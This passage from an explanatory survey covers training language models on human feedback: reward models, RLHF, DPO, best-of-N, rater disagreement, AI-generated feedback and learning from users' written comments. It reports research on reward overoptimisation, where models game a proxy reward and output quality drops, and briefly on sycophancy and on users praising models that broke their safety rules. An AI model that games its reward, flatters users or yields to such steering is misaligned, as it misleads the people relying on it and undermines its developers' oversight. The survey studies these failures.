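In the preprint of their survey, Fernandes and colleagues omit the minus sign from this loss but still say to minimise it. Minimising the loss as printed would train the reward model to score the rejected output above the preferred one. In the example, the loss would be log 0.69 = −0.37, and swapping the two rewards would lower it to log 0.31 = −1.17. Stiennon and colleagues, whose loss the survey describes, include the minus sign.

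Only the differences between rewards matter, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4, and the scale has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one afterwards by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0.

### Five routes to better text

Developers can use judgements to improve generated text in several ways. In the formulas below, π(y | x) is the probability that the generator being trained assigns to output y given input x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original generator assigns to it.

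**Imitating approved outputs.** Developers keep the outputs that raters approved, D₊, and train the generator to make them more probable. They minimise

−Σ log π(y | x), summed over all (x, y) in D₊

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 in this way, on human-written texts and on model outputs with the highest possible rating. Imitation needs no reward model, but it makes no use of outputs the raters disliked. In a 2022 comparison that Fernandes and colleagues cite, reinforcement learning against a reward model produced dialogue that people preferred more often and that broke fewer rules.

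**Modelling output and feedback jointly.** Here the model learns to predict an output together with the feedback f it received, which lets it learn from bad outputs too. Developers minimise

−log π(y, f | x) = −log π(y | x) − log π(f | y, x)

Some methods train only on the feedback term, so the model learns to predict what raters will think. Others give the model the feedback f as input and minimise −log π(y | f, x). The model learns what good and bad outputs look like, and the developer requests a good one when the system is in use. Because f can take any form, this method also works with written comments.

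**Reinforcement learning with a penalty.** This is the usual form of RLHF. Developers maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The number λ, which papers usually write as β, sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original generator. If training has made an output a hundred times more probable and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46, which reduces a reward of 1.2 to 0.74. The logarithm of this probability ratio, averaged over the trained generator's outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty stops the generator from collapsing into a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

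In one experiment, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Part of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model to the reference summaries about 65% of the time.

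**Direct preference optimisation.** DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. For any reward r, the generator that does best on the penalised objective above has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ · log Z(x)

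The last term is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels when the pairwise loss subtracts one reward from the other. Developers can therefore train the generator directly on comparisons, by minimising

−log σ(λ · log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − λ · log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)))

The generator acts as its own reward model. With λ at 0.1, the value Banerjee and colleagues use, a gap of 0.8 as in the worked example requires the odds between the preferred and the rejected output to shift by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. Modest changes to the probability of each word can produce a shift this large in a long text, because the word probabilities are multiplied together.

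**Choosing the best of N.** The last route leaves the generator alone. It produces N candidate outputs, and the system returns the one with the highest reward:

ŷ = the y with the largest r(x, y) among y₁, …, y_N

Translation researchers generate N candidates and keep the one that scores highest on a quality metric trained on human assessments. The method is simple and easy to switch off, but each answer takes N times as much computation to generate. It also moves the output distribution away from the original, by a KL divergence usually calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 1.8 for N = 16 and about 5.9 for N = 1,000.

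### Overoptimisation

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N both search for outputs with a high predicted reward, and some of the outputs they find score highly partly because of errors in the prediction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts from a simple case in which the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, an output that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. This kind of noise reduces the average gain but never turns it into a loss. The paper's experiment shows that optimizing against real reward models can produce losses.

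Measuring the effect takes far more judgements than Gao and colleagues could afford to buy, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimised a generator against those. The small model's score kept climbing. The large model's score, which counted as the truth, rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed these curves:

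best-of-N: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the small reward model and on its training data. For best-of-N the peak comes at d = a / 2b, and for reinforcement learning at d = e^(a/b − 1). Beyond the peak, increasing d makes the text worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it also held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

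Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward. Reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, twice the figure in the survey by Fernandes and colleagues. A larger generator gained less from optimisation but overoptimised about as much. The penalty for drifting from the original generator worked like stopping early, since the true reward at a given distance was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

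Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same curve with human raters rather than a model's scores. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation against their reward model, but less after heavy optimisation.

DPO is still prone to overoptimisation, even though it drops the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length, a well-known shortcut, changed the trade-off but did not eliminate the decline in quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation can begin before training has finished its first pass through the data.

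The decline can also be quick. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a model during training on legal reasoning, where the true measure of an answer is correctness, not human preference. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the answers averaged 86 more words and had more citations and legal jargon.

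How far can a developer safely push? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of data. In their mathematical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Allowing K to grow beyond log M risks overoptimisation, and stopping well short of it wastes data.

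The test of the part of the law about data used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, with the number of comparisons (M) ranging from 600 to 300,000. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gain when the labels were clean, and about 95 to 96% when noise had flipped a third of them. Log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that returns diminish severely. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Nobody has yet checked the law with human judges.

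### Raters who disagree, and raters who agree and are wrong

These methods treat the raters' choices as the correct answers to predict. Yet in the project by Stiennon and colleagues, two researchers comparing the same summaries agreed only 73% of the time. Hired raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, after detailed instructions, regular feedback and access to a shared chat room for questions. In an earlier project with less supervision, the raters liked the summaries but the researchers did not. The 77% agreement is an achievement, but it shows that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, which may differ from the wider public's.

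Many projects do not report statistics on agreement between raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which included no such statistics in their methods sections.

Even high agreement isn't proof of quality, since raters can share a bias. Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which people of different backgrounds disagreed about what counts as toxic, and others in which training on human feedback moved models towards US liberal views on controversial topics. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, where a model flatters or agrees with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Most preference data also record what someone liked at the time, which may not serve their longer-term interests.

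Most training methods ignore disagreement among raters, so a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, try to use this disagreement. Their method assumes that each comparison has a hidden true answer: the first output is better, the second is better, or they tie. It alternates between estimating the true answers from how reliable each rater seems to be and estimating each rater's reliability from how often they matched those answers. When the estimates settle, it drops the probable ties and gives more weight in the DPO loss to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

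The method lowers the weight of split votes only moderately. For each set of votes, it computes s = 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the split in bits. At the setting used for the main DPO result, the weight is ½(tanh(s) + 1). When five equally reliable raters agree, H is 0 and the weight is 0.88. When they split three to two, H is 0.97 and the weight is 0.51, more than half the weight for full agreement.

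The re-estimated labels matter more than the weighting. On MultiPref, a dataset in which crowdworkers and experts judged the same pairs, re-estimation raised the share of ties from 12% under simple voting to 29%. A Llama model trained by DPO with the full method won 46.6% of its contests on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 43.7% for ordinary DPO. Removing the weighting lowered the win rate to 45.4%, while removing the re-estimated labels lowered it to 42.5%.

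Most of the other scores also rose, but the score of a Qwen model trained by DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on the same test. The largest gain, on a second dataset, recovered only part of an earlier loss. A DPO variant called SimPO had cut the Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and reliability weighting raised it to 26.1%. Both benchmarks rely on an LLM judge, a language model that compares outputs in place of a person, so the results do not show that people would notice the improvement.

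A more fundamental objection to assuming a hidden true answer is that raters may differ because their values differ. If so, a rater who often sides with the minority will look unreliable, and the method will give that person's ratings less weight. Huang and colleagues describe the true answer as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but this does not change the effect on the minority.

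A different approach is to help people judge better. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that breaks two long responses into short claims, each with one piece of information. It fades claims that have little to do with the question and draws links between similar claims in the two responses. Raters can still read the original texts.

In a test with 160 crowdworkers, each person made five comparisons with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain of their answers, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points. Some participants found the extra detail distracting on simple questions.

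"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels in a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. Its creators reported agreement of only about 63% on such judgements, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable opinions. The test covered only ten questions, none of which needed specialist knowledge. Shi and colleagues say that the interface does not suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, which a list of claims does not preserve.

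### Replacing the rater

Human judgements are slow and expensive, and some are unpleasant to make. Fernandes and colleagues cite press reports of annotators who earned two dollars an hour or less for reading toxic text. Many developers therefore get some of their judgements from language models. A model can criticise and revise its own output, or a separate model can judge it. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people supply written principles and a model applies them to judge each case.

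Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to give useful feedback only because developers had already trained it on human feedback.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30, while an AI comparison costs 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, including the cost of generating the texts. For $1,000, a developer can buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI comparisons of helpfulness.

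They spent equal budgets on human and AI comparisons and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An LLM judge then compared each trained model's responses with reference responses. At every budget where they tried both, from $100 to $1,000, the AI comparisons did at least as well as the human ones. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. One model's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 88% to 79% at $1,000, as more of its responses broke off mid-sentence.

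Human comparisons needed a much bigger budget. At $13,000, the best human dataset overtook the AI data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries. For the Llama model, the best result on summaries was 59% with human data and 72% with AI data. A small amount of human data could even make a model worse. The Qwen model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and it needed about 6,000 to recover. Mixing human and AI data didn't help, at least in the proportions that Banerjee and colleagues tried.

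These results are strong evidence about cost but weaker evidence about quality. One language model produced the labels and another gave the final verdicts, and the two may share biases that people lack, such as a preference for longer answers. Banerjee and colleagues checked the final judge against two of themselves on 50 comparisons for each task. It agreed with them between 66% and 78% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. The judge therefore agrees with a person about as often as another person does, but 50 comparisons are too few to reveal a systematic bias.

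When labels are easy to obtain, the choice of what to label also becomes more important. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large language model to label all its response pairs and compares ways of choosing them. A model trained by DPO on the pairs from an existing dataset improved its average score on four benchmarks by 0.037, while one trained on pairs chosen another way improved by 0.137. But a reward model trained on the newly chosen pairs improved by only 0.100 on its own benchmark, compared with 0.295 for the existing pairs, so data that suit one training method may be poor for another.

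AI feedback had still not displaced human feedback in 2026. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF with human annotators the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals and values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers rely heavily on RLHF, while one major provider uses Constitutional AI. *Who's in Charge?* reports that training now often includes synthetic data that models generate from written specifications or constitutions, but that human feedback remains central. Developers disclose little about their methods, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate the share of judgements that now come from models.

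## Written comments, edits and remarks in conversation

A written comment can identify the fault in an output, an edit can show a better version, and a rubric can give a grader a written list of criteria. Rubrics and comments such as "this is about pilots, not travellers" need an extra step before training, because a training algorithm needs numbers or target texts.

### Reasons, instructions and verdicts

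A written comment can contain a reason, an instruction or only a judgement. A rater who writes "This is about pilots, not travellers" is giving a reason for judging the passage badly. "Give the entry rules for travellers" is an instruction. Developers can guess at the reason behind it, but a rater who was happy with the passage and wanted more information might write the same thing. "That's wrong" is only a judgement, and gives developers no more information than a low score.

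A comment that says how to fix an answer can be more useful for repairing it than one that only says what is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model insert errors into good responses, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential step. Another model then tried to repair each response, with or without a short comment in the style of a chat user. Comments that explained how to fix the error raised the share of repaired responses by about 9 percentage points for a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and by about 32 points for a small one, Qwen3-8B. Comments that only named the problem raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and comments that only called the answer wrong raised it by about 3 and 10. For someone deciding whether to trust the pilots passage, however, "this is about pilots"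 is more useful than "give the entry rules", because it is enough to reject the passage.

Instructions also differ in what they imply about the original answer. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each user message into separate points and compare each with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every response that fully satisfies that request already meets it, and a "Spec" if only some do. It is "Null" if it gives no usable direction for the original request.

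For the question about travel restrictions, "give the rules for travellers" is a Fix, "put them in a table" is a Spec, and "what's the weather in Miami?" is Null. The label depends on the original request as well as the wording of the comment. "Keep it under 100 words" is a Fix if the user had set that limit at the start, and a Spec otherwise. A Spec may explain why this user was dissatisfied, but it does not show that the answer failed to meet the original request.

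In a dataset of real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. If those labels are roughly right, most of what users write after an answer doesn't identify anything that every good answer needs.

### From a comment to a training signal

One way to use a comment is to have a model rewrite the output and then train on the rewrite. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), when few models could follow a comment at all. In a preliminary test, they told models of different sizes to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence containing up to ten. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, produced the exact target sentence more than a negligible share of the time. Size is now less of a barrier, since Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, repaired about four in five of the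 damaged responses in the 2026 experiment when a comment explained the fix.

Scheurer and colleagues developed the method further in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), under the name imitation learning from language feedback. Given an input x, an output y and a comment f, it works as follows:

1. The model writes several refinements ỹ, sampled from π(ỹ | x, y, f).
2. A selection step keeps the refinement that incorporates the most feedback.
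3. Developers train the model to produce that refinement from the input alone, by minimising −log π(ỹ | x).

The comment does not appear in the last formula, so the generator has to learn to write the better text without it. In summarisation, training on refinements outperformed training on human-written summaries, and combining comments with comparisons worked better than either alone.

An edit makes the first two steps unnecessary, because a person has already written the refinement. Developers can also use the original and the edited version as a training pair for DPO, with the edited version as the preferred output.

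According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, a model that rewrites a text to correct one fact may also change the organisation, level of detail or style. Training on the rewrite then teaches all of those changes as if the user had wanted them.

Refinements can also help reinforcement learning when every attempt fails. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If eight responses all score 0, none is above the average and the model learns nothing. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called GOLF for such cases. It puts the failed responses and written critiques of them into a single prompt, generates new attempts, and swaps a successful one into the group. If that response scores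 1, the average rises to 1/8, so the successful response gets an advantage of 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8.

The table gives average scores on open-ended tasks after training with different signals. A language model supplied all the scores and critiques used in training, and GPT-4o judged the results.

| Training signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
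| Score from 1 to 10, using a rubric for each prompt | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| Comparison with a reference response | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| The same comparison, plus critiques of single responses | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Rubrics improved on plain scores by about four points for both models. Critiques of single responses added a point for Llama and nothing for Qwen, so most of GOLF's advantage probably comes from showing the model several failed attempts together. GOLF also matched the final result of training on comparisons alone in fewer than half as many training steps. But for Llama, nearly half of GOLF's lead over single-response critiques comes from one measure, a win rate corrected for length.

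A model can also learn to predict the comment. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, used this to teach self-correction. A teacher model has the correct answer to a maths problem and comments on a student model's wrong attempts without giving the answer away. The student learns to predict those comments without seeing the answer, so it must work out what is wrong from the failed attempt. It can then comment on its own attempts and revise them. The student did better with its own comments than with those from a teacher that had the answers. However, every training problem had a checkable answer, so the result may not hold for questions like the one about travel restrictions.

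Another approach compares the model's behaviour with and without the comment. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, call their version self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). After a user replies to a response, SDPO calculates the probability of each token in that response twice, once from the conversation up to that point and once with the user's reply added to the prompt. For token yᵢ, the learning signal is

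Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

where x is the conversation and o is the user's reply. Training makes tokens with a positive Aᵢ more likely and tokens with a negative Aᵢ less likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence beginning with "YES", and complains that the answer should have been only YES or NO. With the complaint in the prompt, the words after "YES" become less probable. If the probability of the comma after "YES" fell from 0.5 to 0.05, its Aᵢ would be log 0.1, or −2.3. SDPO therefore needs no rewritten response and avoids the problem of incidental changes.

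Developers can also leave the generator unchanged and add stored comments to the prompt when a similar question comes up. This is easy to undo, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* tested four memory systems on MemoryBench, which simulates user feedback and then tests systems on new tasks. With Qwen3-8B, the four systems' average scores ranged from 43.0 to 47.5, below the 49.2 that the model scored without memory. The stored material may have distracted the model as often as it helped.

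Feedback can also change which documents a system retrieves. In *DMA*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2025) used live feedback to update a ranking of documents, and users' satisfaction with their sessions rose from 62% to 77% in a trial of several months. Most of that feedback was votes and clicks, though, so the trial provides little evidence about written comments.

### Training, stopping and asking again

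Comments can also train a reward model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies this for work that only a few experts can judge well. The study replaced human experts with Claude Opus, a much stronger model than the ones in training, which wrote a critique of each output and then scored it from 0 to 100.

Ye and Benton set two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. In each case, the reward model was initially the same model as the generator. The basic loop has four steps:

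1. Train the generator against the reward model.
2. Stop when the expert's scores show that overoptimisation has set in.
3. Collect new comments from the expert on what the generator now writes.
4. Update the reward model with those comments and continue training.

They measured how much of the performance gap each method recovered between the untrained generator and one trained directly on the expert's own scores. Training on those scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The gap was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 80% of it for stories means a gain of about 31 points.

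| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Improving the generator's prompt instead of training it | None | 25% |
| Reward model with rubrics drawn from comments | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on comments, smaller budgets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
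| Reward model fine-tuned on comments, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

To create the rubrics, Claude Opus read ten outputs with its own critiques and the weaker model's, then wrote grading instructions meant to bring the weaker model's scores closer to its own. Ye and Benton generated many rubrics and combined the three whose scores best matched the expert's. They then had the expert check 100 outputs after every 50 training steps. These checks and the selection of rubrics used most of the expert's judgements.

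The rubrics helped with stories, but rewriting the rubrics after the first update helped little further. For the research plans, they did no better than the reward model's original instructions. Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge of such plans, so explicit guidance may have helped it less.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The reward model learned to reproduce both the expert's scores and the expert's critiques, and Ye and Benton updated it at fixed intervals instead of waiting for overoptimisation. The model needed thousands of examples at the start, because fine-tuning on a small number made its judgements match the expert's less closely than before.

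Comments on the generator's later outputs also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted training from scratch, reward models from the second and third rounds of feedback recovered the full gap, but the one from the first round did not. The first-round model had been trained only on stories from the untrained generator, which did not include the kinds of story the generator produced later in training.

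The clearest evidence that written feedback helps comes from training without it. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, led to overoptimisation within 200 steps in every round. New scores brought it back into line with the expert each time, but only briefly. Reward models trained on the expert's critiques without the scores did as well as those trained on both.

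Even so, the two models differ in more than the feedback they were trained on. The model trained on critiques writes an assessment before it gives a score, while the model trained on scores gives a score directly. Some of the extra robustness may come from writing an assessment, whatever the expert's comments contained. Ye and Benton ran this test only with Qwen3-8B, and ran each method only once or twice. Claude Opus supplied both the feedback and the final scores, so the results show how efficiently a model can learn another model's standards. Human experts may be less consistent, and their comments are likely to be shorter.

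### Remarks that users volunteer

People also comment on a chatbot's answers without being asked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in the first 300 conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. They removed offensive and non-English conversations, which left 223, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. They sorted this feedback into five categories. The examples in the table are invented replies to the pilots passage, except for the last, which follows a better answer.

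| Category | Number found | Example | What the remark gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | 37 | "What are the restrictions for travellers?" | An instruction, with the fault left unstated |
| Point out an error, with a correction | 18 | "No, that's for pilots. I need the rules for travellers." | A reason and an instruction |
| Point out an error, without a correction | 13 | "That's wrong." | A verdict |
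| Ask for clarification | 24 | "Does this apply to tourists?" | A hint that something is missing |
| Positive feedback | 9 | "Thanks, that's what I needed." | A verdict |

Only one of the categories regularly includes the rater's reason, and it accounts for fewer than a fifth of the remarks. Praise is even rarer, probably because users can get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it.

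Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used a language model to search the whole collection, and it extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback. In a check against the hand-labelled conversations, 43% of the passages it extracted were real feedback, and it found 58% of the feedback present. They trained three small models on the responses that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the originals had not been trained as chat assistants, so training on almost any decent conversations might have helped them.

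Liu, Zhang and Choi are more sceptical in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message in 109 conversations and agree that feedback is common, especially in long exchanges, but argue that it is a noisy signal to learn from. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M they were also of lower quality. In the examples the researchers looked at, some users had tried to get around the model's safety rules and praised it for complying. Training on praised responses would reward the model for complying with such requests.

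Complaints also gave disappointing results. Liu and colleagues took responses that users had complained about and had a stronger model answer each request twice, once from scratch and once using the original response and the complaint. A reward model chose the answer that used the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was not. Training on answers that used complaints improved results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on the longer, more complex requests in WildBench.

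### A fault in the feedback or in the judge?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) reply that the problem lies in the evaluation. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, first removing those that would not help other users with the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the remark is useful for that person but does not show that the recipe was bad. The filter kept 48% of the complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

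Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B then each revised every response twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had resolved the issue. In separate comparisons, it was given both revisions but not the complaint, and chose the better one.

| Result on real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
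| Issue resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback, all cases | 33% | 35% |
| Judge preferred it where only that revision had resolved the issue | 34% | 54% |

The main finding is in the last row, which covers cases where one revision had dealt with the user's complaint and the other had not. The LLM judge preferred the successful revision only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% of the time for Qwen3-8B. The second figure is better, but still poor if the issue the user raised was real.

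Experiments with deliberately inserted errors help to explain this. When the judge compared an original response with an almost identical copy containing errors, it chose the original at least 96% of the time, so it could recognise most of the errors when little else had changed. But revisions change other things too. Those made without feedback more often improved tone, layout or concision, while those made with feedback more often corrected the content. The judge seems to have given too much weight to polish.

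Models also had more trouble judging errors that they could not fix themselves. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct one of two revisions by Qwen3-8B in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without feedback, and in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. LLM judges may therefore be least reliable in the cases where a user's comment helps most.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these figures suggest. Human annotators checked 63 of the automatic decisions about whether a revision had resolved the issue. Cohen's kappa for agreement was only 0.24 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. The 34% and 54% depend on those decisions because they cover only cases where the checking model found that one revision had worked and the other had not. If many of those decisions are wrong, some of the judge's apparent mistakes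 may have been reasonable choices.

The test of whether a revision addressed the complaint also favours feedback by design, because only one of the two writers had seen the complaint. Nobody checked the direct comparisons by hand, because the annotators found the responses too long and specialised to compare reliably.

The reply also does not fully answer Liu and colleagues. The judge's inability to see the complaint might explain the 19%, but not the 48%, because the reward model that produced that figure could see it. Some of the complaints Liu and colleagues used may have been personal preferences of the kind that Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out. The 2026 experiments only revised individual answers, so they do not show whether training on complaints makes a generator better. They do show, most convincingly with the inserted errors, that a low win rate from an LLM judge is not enough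 to prove feedback useless.

### Training on conversations

Two methods from 2026 provide the missing tests of training. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied SDPO to 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat made up of the roughly 3% of conversations that contain signs of feedback. They also applied it to the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

| Qwen3-8B | Before | After SDPO on selected conversations | After SDPO on random conversations |
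|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but some were measured without an LLM judge. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses obey instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro has fixed answers. Selecting conversations with feedback roughly doubled the improvement on both tests and avoided the slight loss in maths and coding. Noise therefore reduces the gains, but the conversations are still useful.

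Results for other models varied. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. Training it only to imitate the responses in the conversations cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, partly because older models had written those responses and users had often been dissatisfied with them. Whatever is useful for training in these conversations is mostly in the users' replies.

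SDPO uses a user's whole message to update the model's general behaviour. SLIFT, the method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, is more selective because it treats Fix and Spec points differently. It trains one small add-on to the model with a version of SDPO, using only the Fix points. It uses the Spec points to train a second add-on, which decides whether a finished response needs further refinement. Neither add-on is trained on Null points.

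On MemoryBench, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO raised it to 49.6. For Ministral3-14B, SLIFT raised the average from 49.8 to 53.2, and SDPO lowered it to 48.7. When Li, Pan and colleagues sent Fix and Spec points through the same add-on, Ministral's average dropped to 51.1, so keeping them apart seems to help. The second add-on learns when to do nothing from examples of responses that needed no change. Without them, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, probably because unnecessary refinements broke instructions that the first draft had followed.

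MemoryBench uses simulated users, whose feedback is usable much more often than that of real users. A language model rated feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, supported and possible to act on. In the MemoryBench training data, 97% of tasks had such feedback, compared with 50% in a dataset of real conversations. Training on the real conversations still raised Ministral's scores, by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. However, its win rate against the original responses rose by only about one point on new requests from the same dataset, and its MMLU-Pro score barely changed.

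The evidence on personalisation comes from simulated users too. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-4B adapt to a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries. Its summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. Real users are unlikely to have such consistent tastes or to express them so regularly.

All of this assumes that the generator can use a comment. Klissarov and colleagues found that strong models often failed to use comments on hard problems, and in one example Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the same wrong answer after a precise correction. They trained it by reinforcement learning on conversations with the teacher model, rewarding it when it eventually reached the right answer. Although the training covered only maths, the model's success rate with a teacher rose from 42% to 56% on language puzzles and from 33%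 to 37% on competitive programming. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers produced almost no change on either.

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) used similar training with simulated teachers and found that it also helped when a request left out important information. The trained models made fewer premature attempts and asked for the missing information more often, especially after a preliminary stage that taught them to ask questions.

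A model that is more willing to accept corrections may also accept bad ones. Klissarov and colleagues say their training may encourage sycophancy, but they did not test for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO cannot distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Such attempts already occur in the data, where some users praised models for breaking their safety rules.

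## Corrections to a model's reasons

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose a classifier decides whether a passage answers a question about travel restrictions, and it accepts any passage containing the word "travelers". It will often be right about passages on entry rules, but it will also wrongly accept the pilots passage. Correcting only that verdict does not identify the cause of the error. If raters can see that the verdict depended on "travelers", they can correct the reason, and that correction may carry over to other passages.

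### Explain, mark, update

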